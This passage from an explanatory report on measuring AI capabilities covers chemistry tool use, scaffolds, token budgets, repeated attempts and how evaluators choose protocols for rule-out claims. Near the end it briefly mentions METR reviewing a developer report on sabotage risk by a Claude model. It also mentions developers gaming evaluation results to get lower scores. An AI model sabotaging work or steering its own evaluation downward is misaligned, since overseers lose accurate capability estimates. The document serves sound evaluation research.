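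On the specialised tasks of 2024, nearly all the errors came from the software, because the agent usually only had to call the right predictor once. In Crucible Bench, agents have to choose a method, divide up a computing budget and judge the output. Liu and colleagues sorted errors by what was wrong with the answer, not by whether the agent or the tool was at fault, so the two studies can't be compared exactly. But on the energy, barrier and related calculations, all 14 models made errors even in runs where every calculation finished within budget. Scores on tasks like these depend more on the model than scores on tasks where the agent only passes a question to a reaction predictor.

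GLM-5.3 failed one retrosynthesis task because of a formatting error rather than a chemistry error. It found 15 routes and chose ten to submit, all of which passed the grader's validator. It then retyped the ten by hand into the submission, closed a bracket too early, and scored 0 because the grader could not parse the answer. Under METR's scheme this would count as a spurious failure, so the score with tools slightly understates what GLM-5.3 can do.

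### Retrieval as a different kind of tool

In the studies so far, the model decides when to call a tool. Retrieval can work without that decision if a search program finds documents related to the question and places them in the prompt before the model starts. The model then doesn't have to choose a tool or format an input for it, but it still has to handle text that may be irrelevant.

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ChemRAG-Bench, a set of 1,932 chemistry questions. Eight models answered with and without the five best-matching passages from a collection of papers, patents, textbooks, database entries and encyclopedia articles. Retrieval raised scores by a relative 17.4% on average. Six models clearly improved, one barely changed, and the score of ChemLLM, a small model trained specially for chemistry, fell by 12.6%.

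All eight models predate 2026, but the results by task are still informative because they resemble those for ChemToolAgent. On Mol-Instructions, which asks about molecules and reactions, GPT-4o's score rose from 28.8 to 53.2 with retrieval. On 303 chemistry questions from MMLU, its score fell from 74.6% to 73.9%, or two fewer correct answers. OpenAI's o1 had one fewer correct answer, and the larger Llama 3.1 model had four fewer. Chance could easily explain differences this small, so retrieval probably made no difference to these models on the MMLU questions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned the relevant material in training.

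The choice of documents strongly affected GPT-3.5's scores. With patents alone, it went from 29.0 to 56.7 on Mol-Instructions but stayed at 49.2% on the MMLU questions. The patents may contain some of the reactions in the test, in which case part of the Mol-Instructions gain came from looking up answers. With textbooks alone, the model gained three points on MMLU and almost nothing on Mol-Instructions. When Zhong and colleagues combined all the collections, its Mol-Instructions score was 45.8, about 11 points lower than with patents alone, apparently because the search program ranked less useful passages above the patents. An evaluator who adds every available source can therefore end up with a weaker test than one who picks the right source.

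### Whether exam questions still suffer

Developers now publish some scores for the same model with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both kinds of score for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, meant to be difficult even for specialists.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 8.4 |
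| Claude Fable 5 | 56.5 | 63.9 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |

The tools let the models search the web, fetch web pages, and run code. The gain for Opus 5 is about six standard errors by Miller's formula. Some of it could come from finding the answers online. To guard against this, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had another model read every transcript for answers taken from such sources, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

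So tools don't lower exam scores in general. But many of these questions depend on obscure facts, which a search engine can help find. The 2024 losses appeared on questions where the agent had no suitable tool. ArxivMath is probably closer to that case, since its problems, drawn from recent mathematics papers, mostly require reasoning. On its 49 problems, with four attempts at each, Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, a difference of one answer in 196. The tools didn't visibly lower the score, but it was already too high for them to raise it much.

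Neither test is a chemistry exam. We found no replication, with a current model, of the 2024 loss on chemistry questions. We also found no matching scores with and without tools for a current model on a closed-book science test such as GPQA. It is still unclear whether chemistry software would lower the exam scores of a model like Opus 5.

Research outside chemistry gives some reason to think that the problem persists. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) uses 500 pairs of questions in ten fields. In each pair, one question needs the available tool, while the other is outside the tool's function but can be answered from memory. The study also asks the second question with no tool available, to confirm that the model can answer it. Adding one sentence about the tool's purpose to the prompt raised the share of these second questions that a model answered by up to 45.6 percentage points. The model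 with the largest gain had therefore answered at most 54.4% of them when it had the tool but not the added sentence. The sentence also made models use the tool less on some questions that needed it.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that Gemini 3, a leading model, did worse on simple questions within its own ability when it could use tools. Its average score over eight attempts fell by 11.49%, and the Llama models' fell by 49.15%. Tools may not explain the whole drop. If the simple questions were the ones a model had already answered correctly without tools, it would get some wrong on a second try with or without them.

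Both of Yu and colleagues' hypotheses about the cause have some support. An appendix to *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes two ways that tool outputs mislead a model. A search may return a wrong value that displaces a correct one from memory, or it may return nothing, after which the model gives up on an answer it could have remembered. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) examines the burden of tool use itself. It divides the difference in performance between plain reasoning and tool use into three parts: the loss from writing in the format that tool calls require, the overhead of following the tool-use procedure, and the gain from running the tool. Tools lower a score whenever the first two outweigh the gain. On a question the model can already answer, the gain is close to zero, so even a small overhead produces a net loss.

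The same method would work on chemistry questions and would not require a large study. The three exam sets that Yu and colleagues used contain 386 questions in total.

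## How the scaffold and the budget change the score

Changing the scaffold or the budget can move a model's score on the same task by tens of points. The scaffold determines what the model sees at each step, and the budget limits how long it can work. Most measurements of these effects come from games, coding and cybersecurity, so applying them to chemistry takes some judgement.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

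ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple 2D games without instructions. An agent has to work out the goal and the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

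The two harnesses differ in context management, which is how a scaffold handles the growing record of a long task. A game can take hundreds of moves, spread over many requests to the model. On the Standard harness, Astra has to decide what to keep in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter uses compaction, which replaces older material with a summary.

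The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran every level on both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
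| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at "high". The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every level.

On the Standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at "low" reasoning effort to 62.7% at "max". Reasoning effort made little difference on the Provider Adapter, partly because the scores were already close to the ceiling. Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

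OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion. OpenAI didn't publish a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

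Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%.

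The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to a rule-out claim because OpenAI offers both settings to its ordinary API customers. An evaluator who ran only the Standard harness would have had an elicitation gap of at least 37 points without knowing it.

### Whether elaborate loops help

Scaffolds also differ in their loops. METR uses the simple ReAct loop described earlier and a more complicated scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the top-rated action.

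Developers have put a lot of work into their own coding products, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no evidence that Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex gives models a longer time horizon than a general scaffold. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

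METR suggests that these products may do less well in tests because people mostly use them interactively and check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, although no user was present. The comparison covers only two models, both from 2025, but a newer test gave a similar result. *SWE-Serve* (2026) has 53 engineering tasks on the software that runs AI models, each run three times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with the general scaffold mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in Codex, which is three fewer successful runs out of 159, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code, which is nine fewer.

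In *PostTrainBench* (2026), by contrast, where agents train another language model, developers' own scaffolds consistently beat the open-source OpenCode with the same model, except for Opus 4.5, which scored about the same in both. But the OpenCode figures come from single runs, so some of the differences may be noise. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on coding tasks and found that success rates varied substantially between them when the model was held fixed. The choice of scaffold can affect the score, but the developer's own scaffold isn't reliably the best.

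*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested how much an elaborate harness improves an agent's results on machine-learning competition tasks, which give the agent up to 24 hours to build a good predictive model. The largest gain came from letting the language model read files and run code itself instead of only writing a script for the harness to run. Once the model could do this, different ways of organising the search for solutions made no significant difference when the agent worked in separate sessions. The agent won more medals when it worked in a single long session that it organised for itself.

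Adding more agents didn't help either. On a subset of 14 tasks, the plain session won a medal in 55.7% of runs, compared with 52.4% for three parallel sessions and 33.3% for three sessions that could message each other. Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published systems with the same models, hardware and time limit. With the strongest models, none significantly outperformed the plain session. They built the plain agent themselves and may have tuned it better than the other systems, although they fixed bugs and tried different settings in those systems to reduce that risk.

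Scaffolds seem to have made more difference to older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. GPT-4o solved 23.2% with one scaffold and 38.8% with another, which took the model through fixed steps for finding, repairing and checking a fault, without an agent loop. The scores come from different sources, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. In the competition tasks, too, a published system scored higher on average than the plain session only with the relatively small Gemma 4 31B, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

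Small changes can still help strong models. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, changed one instruction in a Codex-based agent to encourage the model to stop and report when it had difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation with only a reminder of the goal. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. The runs also cost more, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

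In a second experiment, Rodionov had the script restart lost games instead of leaving that decision to the model. This closed 34% to 60% of the gap to an agent designed specifically for these games, even though the original agent's task description already included instructions on when to restart.

The wording of tool descriptions can also have a large effect. *When Tools Get in the Way* found this by adding one sentence about a tool's purpose.

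Together, these results suggest that an evaluator testing a strong model can start with a simple loop, provided it preserves the model's reasoning and gives the model the files and code execution it needs. Checking for faults is probably a better use of time than adding more agents. METR, for example, had to rescore some runs because its scoring code rejected correct answers that contained stray spaces or line breaks.

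### Token and tool-call limits

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the effect of token budgets most extensively on cyberattack tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so a steady rise in the score requires exponentially more tokens.

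Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts them off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a cyber task can be, measured by the time a human would need, for a model to succeed 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in this measure was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

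AISI's hardest test in this work is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed all 32 steps with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers this simulation and one of an industrial control system. It reports that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved scores by up to 59%, and that the scores had still not levelled off.

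Larger budgets affect scores differently in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than evaluators typically use. The table shows the average gain over the score at the typical budget, or at the upper end of the range where published budgets vary.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
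|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The size of these gains depends on the starting budget. AISI also reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Their gains in the table are small because the typical budgets there are already large. HealthBench differs because its scores stopped rising within a typical budget of only 16,000 tokens.

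McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help when a model can use them to search, revise or check its work. If that is right, extra tokens should help more on a chemistry task in which an agent runs and corrects calculations than on a question that depends on recalling a fact. None of these benchmarks tests chemistry specifically, so evaluators would need to run chemistry tasks at several token budgets to confirm this.

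A limit on tool calls or turns can also stop an agent while it still has plenty of tokens left. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the cyber tests, allowed up to 1,000 turns and found that newer models kept improving as the limit rose. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, going beyond the usual upper limit of 250 turns, which corresponds to the 16 million tokens in the table, added almost nothing. If a score stops rising as the token budget grows, an evaluator should check that a turn limit isn't the cause.

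Low token limits are useful for comparing models over time. AISI caps its regular cyber tests at 2.5 million tokens for this reason, and acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. For a rule-out claim, the cost of a single run is a poor reason to set a low cap. AISI's cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which many attackers could afford. A full evaluation costs far more because it needs many tasks and repeated runs.

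### More attempts, and who can recognise success

Evaluators can also use a budget for several separate attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.1, pass@k is about 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22.

This formula applies to a single task and can mislead if an evaluator applies it to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model scores 10% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a one-in-ten chance on every task, it should solve about 65 of them when given ten attempts at each. But if it can only ever solve the same ten tasks, and solves them every time, it will still solve ten. The average score on one attempt is the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to repeat each task to distinguish them.

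Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. A user who picks one answer at random has a 10% chance of being right, however many answers the model produces. If the user can check all ten answers without effort or expense, the chance rises to the full 65%. Most real cases fall between the two.

Agents have the same problem when they choose among their own answers. Brilliantov and colleagues had an agent make many independent attempts and submit the one that did best on its own checks. The submitted attempt placed 6.8 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard than the agent's best attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam and counted a question as solved if any submission was correct. Compared with the first submission alone, the score rose by 25.2 points when the models were told after each attempt whether they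 were right, and by 9.3 points when they weren't.

In a cyberattack, the attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked, so pass@k may be a fair measure. In chemistry, whether it is fair depends on the task. A program can immediately check whether a SMILES string describes a valid molecule, but confirming a predicted yield may require laboratory work. Agents in Crucible Bench sometimes predicted high yields for reactions that had produced almost nothing, and a user without the expertise to doubt such a prediction would have discovered the error only by running the reaction. Pass@10 would therefore overstate how much the model helps that user, while a single-attempt score would understate how much it helps an expert who can discard bad answers on sight.

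Another drawback of splitting a fixed budget among several attempts is that each attempt gets fewer tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total among ten attempts, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models did worse there with ten short attempts than with one long one.

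### The training-compute comparison

An older way to measure such improvements is by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same result without them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

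Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer's scores on those benchmarks by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the agent scaffold they examined improved scores on a coding test by as much as a more than 10-fold increase would have, at about 80 times the cost per answer.

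Davidson and colleagues found that most enhancements were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute, and some more than a 20-fold increase. People sometimes summarise this as a range of 5 to 20 times, but 20 was not the upper limit. Many of the estimates, including Toolformer's, are lower bounds, and each applies only to particular benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues took the results from other papers and did not have high confidence in the individual figures.

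The closest later estimate, from Epoch AI's 2025 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, is for a change in the models themselves. It puts the gain from early reasoning models at around 10 times on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning was one of the prompting techniques on the 2023 list, but developers now train models to do it, so evaluators shouldn't add the old gain to a current model's score.

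No comparable estimate seems to exist for scaffolds around current models. Recent studies instead measure how the score changes with the test budget, which is more useful for planning an evaluation. Any new training-compute estimate would also have to specify that budget, since a scaffold that adds little at 2.5 million tokens might add much more at 50 million.

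## Whether one protocol can serve every test

One protocol could serve every dangerous-capability evaluation if the same set-up brought out a model's best performance on every task. The 2024 chemistry results suggest that no such set-up existed for GPT-4o, because tools greatly raised its scores on reaction tasks and, if anything, lowered its scores on exams. How much this matters depends on how far a fixed protocol understates the model's performance on each task and on how the evaluator will use the score.

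### Capability as a maximum

Let *S*(*m*, *t*, *e*) be the score that model *m* would average on task *t* under protocol *e*, over many runs and many questions of the same kind. Let *E* be the set of protocols that count as feasible. The model's capability on the task is the highest score that any protocol in the set achieves:

*C*(*m*, *t*) = max *S*(*m*, *t*, *e*), taken over all *e* in *E*

The shortfall of a fixed protocol *e*₀ is *C*(*m*, *t*) − *S*(*m*, *t*, *e*₀), which is the elicitation gap for a single task. It is zero when no feasible protocol does better than *e*₀, and positive otherwise. The protocol can serve every test only if the shortfall is small for every model and task. A small average shortfall isn't enough, because a rule-out claim is about a particular capability.

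Adding protocols to *E* can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so a capability score means little unless the evaluator says what *E* contains. For a rule-out claim, *E* should contain the protocols the relevant adversary could carry out. METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines take this approach, aiming to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, including work by someone who had stolen the model.

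Evaluators can vary the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, but they should use the same grader in every arm and fix the number of attempts according to the threat. Taking the maximum over graders would select the most lenient one, and taking it over the number of attempts would always select the largest number, since pass@k never falls as *k* grows.

### The loss on four chemistry tasks

The table applies these definitions to four of the tasks on which Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Here *E* contains only two protocols, the bare model and ChemToolAgent. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

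| Task | Bare | With tools | Better arm | Shortfall, bare | Shortfall, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction prediction | 12 | 78 | 78 | 66 | 0 |
| Retrosynthesis | 0 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| MMLU-Chemistry | 80.5 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPQA-Chemistry | 40.5 | 33.8 | 40.5 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Average | 33.3 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 27.0 | 4.1 |

An evaluator who could use only one of the two protocols should clearly choose the one with tools. But the averages depend on the mix of tasks. If fewer than about 13% of the tasks had involved reactions and the rest had been exams, the average would have been higher without tools.

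Neither arm is the cautious choice on every task. For GPT-4o, relying on the bare arm would give false reassurance if the danger threshold were 50% on reaction prediction, and relying on the tool arm would do so if the threshold were 75% on MMLU-Chemistry.

Chance could explain the losses on the exams but not those on the reaction tasks. If tools made no real difference to the exam scores, ChemToolAgent would do at least as well as the bare model on all four tasks. The case against relying on a single tool-equipped protocol therefore rests more on ChemCrow, whose much larger loss on MMLU-Chemistry was not due to chance.

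Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the same pattern, averaging 37.8 bare, 59.5 with tools and 62.8 with the better arm for each task. But the better of two arms can still fall short of the model's best score. On MMLU-Chemistry, five worked examples lifted the Claude agent above the bare model, so testing only the bare model and the agent without examples would have given a score at least six points lower.

### Why the agent didn't just ignore its tools

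A single protocol with a generous set of tools would serve every test if tools never lowered a score. One argument that they shouldn't is that an agent doesn't have to call a tool, so it can answer as the bare model would whenever tools are useless.

Yu and colleagues conclude that neither ChemToolAgent nor ChemCrow could fall back on the underlying model's ability when tools offered no advantage. Yet ChemToolAgent had a direct way to do so, because its AiExpert tool used the same model that ran the agent. The agent could have called that tool to get something close to the bare model's answer and returned it.

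The argument fails because an agent that calls no tools still works under different conditions from a bare model. It has to handle the tool descriptions, follow the required format, and judge whether it needs help, which is a skill in itself. It can misjudge this by looking up what it already knows or by guessing at what it doesn't. METR's guidelines class both mistakes as tradeoffs, and correcting one can make the other more common.

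Newer models may judge this better. Claude Opus 5 scored about the same with and without tools on ArxivMath, where the tools seem to have been of little use. If that holds for chemistry, a good tool-equipped agent might come close to the maximum on every task. Evaluators can check by also running the bare model, which usually takes little compute because it involves no long series of tool calls.

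They can also build the fallback themselves by using whichever arm works better for each type of task. A real user could do the same, since a few practice questions would show that the tools help with reactions. But only a user who already recognised the right answers could pick the better of the two arms' answers to each question. On MMLU-Chemistry, picking answers that way could have given GPT-4o a score anywhere from 80.5% to 100%, depending on how often both arms failed on the same questions.

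### The cost of taking the best score

Measured scores contain noise, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose two protocols are equally good, and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error σ. The larger score equals the average of the two plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased and the gap has a mean of 2σ/√π, so the larger score overstates the truth by σ/√π on average, or about 0.56σ. With five equally good protocols, the highest score overstates the truth by about 1.16σ on average.

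On a test of 70 questions with a true score of 75%, the standard deviation of the measured score (σ) is 5.2 points. Taking the better of two protocols would add about 2.9 points to the reported score on average, and taking the best of five would add 6.0.

These figures are for the worst case. If one protocol is much better than the others, it wins whatever the noise, and the bias nearly disappears. The bias is also smaller when the arms answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises every arm's score. For the four chemistry tasks, the average of 60.3 is probably too high by at most 1.4 points, and by that much only if tools made no real difference on either exam.

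The usual remedy is to choose the protocol on one set of questions and report its score on another. A protocol that won the first round through luck has no reason to be lucky again. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies, describes failure to separate the two as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends a three-way split:

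- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning the protocol
- 20% to 30% for the final score, which the evaluators don't look at until tuning is over

Setting questions aside for tuning makes the score on a small test much less precise. Of 70 questions, only 14 to 21 would remain for the final score. To remove a bias of a few points, the evaluator would roughly double the standard error, from 5.2 points to between 9.4 and 11.6. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning questions usually matters more.

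When test questions are scarce, evaluators can tune the protocol on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole test for final scoring. They could also split the test in half, choose a protocol on each half and score it on the other. Every question would then count towards the result, but no question would be used to choose the protocol it is scored under.

Tuning can still fit a protocol too closely to the practice questions. Under METR's guidelines, a practice score much higher than the test score is a warning sign. The guidelines suggest also testing a less heavily tuned agent to see whether the tuning has lowered the test score.

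#### Rule-out claims and rankings

This bias is tolerable for a rule-out claim because it errs on the side of caution. If the best of five scores is well below the danger threshold, the true score of that protocol is probably lower still. If the best score is just above the threshold, the evaluator can rerun that protocol on new questions. The bias will occasionally cause a false alarm, but a few points is small compared with the 66 points that GPT-4o lost on reaction prediction without tools. However, the bias may not make up for a narrow search, because the best score from five poor protocols may still be far too low.

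The same bias can put the wrong model first in a ranking. Suppose two models are equally capable, and an evaluator tries five equally good protocols on one and a single protocol on the other. On the 70-question test, the first model would score about six points higher on average. Trying five on each doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that does equally well under all five gets the full bias, while a model with one clearly superior protocol gets almost none.

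Selection can also lower a score when a developer wants a low one. Evaluators often have to exclude or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons, which gives them some discretion. METR's guidelines say that this discretion should never lower the total score, and that a significantly lower score afterwards is evidence of gaming.

In its guidelines, METR tells evaluators to use the best-performing scaffold or fine-tuned version of a model. The example protocol that accompanied the guidelines, however, averages over repeated runs and over tasks. METR argued there that a test based on whether a model ever succeeds is very noisy, and that people would be tempted to rerun it until they got the result they wanted.

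### The case for a single protocol

The most obvious advantage of a unified protocol like the one *FUSE* proposes is comparability. If a new model scores higher than an old one under the same protocol, the model is the likely reason. If the scaffold changed as well, the higher score could come from the model, the scaffold, or both.

Cost matters too. METR designed its 2024 protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and calculated that ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost a developer $20 million. Each additional arm requires another run of the test, and a proper search for good protocols takes skilled people's time.

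A fixed, published set-up is easier for others to reproduce. Consistent practices are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments on a draft guide from the American standards agency. A tested common scaffold would also prevent some evaluators from using a weak one by accident. METR (2024) ran two open-source agents of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and both did noticeably worse than METR's own very simple agent with the same model.

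Perhaps the best argument is that a protocol fixed in advance gives developers less room to choose their results. Suppose a developer has promised to pause if a model crosses a threshold. METR warned that once the model crosses it, the developer would be under intense pressure to design a new test with a more convenient result. A developer that can also pick the tools and scaffold after seeing some scores may be able to get that result without a new test.

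These are good reasons to keep a fixed protocol for comparing models and following trends, but they don't reduce its shortfall, on which a rule-out claim depends. The shortfall varies too much between tasks and models to be corrected by adding a constant to every score. For bare GPT-4o, it ranged from zero to 66 points over four tasks. In Crucible Bench, some models gained more than twice as much from tools as others.

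Giving models the same prompt can leave their results less comparable than they appear, because the prompt may suit one model better than another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with this by separating how a model produces answers from how evaluators grade them. It recommends that grading always be comparable. How strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the goal, because a prompt that works badly with a model shows little about what the model could do with a better one.

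### Standardising the search

Evaluators can keep much of the benefit of a single protocol by standardising how they search for a good configuration. They would fix in advance the types of configuration to try, the tuning questions, the tuning budget and the rule for choosing among them. The chosen configuration could then differ between models and tasks. For GPT-4o, a rule such as "try the bare model and the tools on practice questions, then use whichever does better" would probably have led to ChemToolAgent for reactions and the bare model for exams. Evaluators would then compare what each model achieved with the same effort.

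The UK AI Security Institute's checklist for elicitation experiments takes this approach. The institute described it in July 2025, after two months of standardising how its teams run such experiments. It said existing methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly across models and tasks. That is a reason to doubt that any one configuration would work everywhere, though the institute's post gives no figures.

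The checklist covers how to run the search. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They guard against leaks between the tuning and test data, and against differences between the two that would make the tuning misleading. They look for and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its external tools appropriately, and work through the prompting techniques that might raise its score. They also report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

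The post does not prescribe a list of tools or a scaffold. The institute regards the more intuitive parts of the work as still-developing norms and has a working group on them. The institute applies the checklist to areas as different as cyberattacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, which would be hard to do with a single configuration.

A NIST draft from August 2026 applies similar reasoning to AI evaluations in general. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the draft gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones.

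An evaluation can use both a standard search and a standard configuration. AISI does something like this with token budgets, since it has measured cyber performance both at its usual low cap and at much higher ones. In chemistry, the standard configuration could show the trend across models, while the search provides the score for the rule-out claim.

### METR's 2024 protocol and its allowance for missed elicitation

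A search can miss things, so some allowance for what it missed seems sensible. METR's example protocol of March 2024 combined the two. It dealt with AI systems that could carry out harmful tasks on their own, and METR said explicitly that it would not catch a model that helps many more people cause a pandemic by giving them advice. It was therefore never a test for hazardous chemistry, but its structure is still useful. It had four main steps:

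1. The evaluators improve the model's fine-tuning, prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, until they think no other team could quickly and predictably do much better on the test.
2. They run the agent on the test tasks, with a token budget worth at least twice what it would cost to pay a human to do each task.
3. They combine the results into a "horizon", a length of task measured in human working time.
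4. They adjust this score for elicitation they may have missed and for any planned increase in scale, then compare it with the danger thresholds.

For the third step, METR sorted tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks about four times as long as the level below. The evaluator adds the success rates from all seven levels to get *L*, and the horizon in hours is 4^*L*/60. In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all tasks of a few minutes, then on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and on none at the rest, so *L* is about 3.3 and the horizon is 1.7 hours.

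To estimate how large the allowance in the fourth step should be, METR ran a separate experiment on 195 fairly easy tasks in coding, research and question answering. In a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had trained further succeeded on 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work.

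An allowance of eight points would have been far too small for bare GPT-4o on reaction prediction. The two results are compatible because METR's simple scaffold already had a command line and Python, the tools that mattered most for many of its tasks, while the bare model in the chemistry study had no reaction predictor. An allowance measured on one set of tasks therefore can't make up for an important tool that is missing on another. METR noted that tasks closer to real threats might leave more room for improvement, since OpenAI had probably done less to optimise for them.

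METR has since moved on from this protocol. In early 2025 it published a new method for measuring the time horizon, and in January 2026 it updated that method with more tasks and new software for running them (METR, 2026). It expected to make further changes as models improved. METR has also begun to review developers' own risk reports, including one from Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But the international guide of July 2026, which doesn't cover tests of agents, still refers evaluators to the 2024 protocol.

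### Checking that the search was good enough

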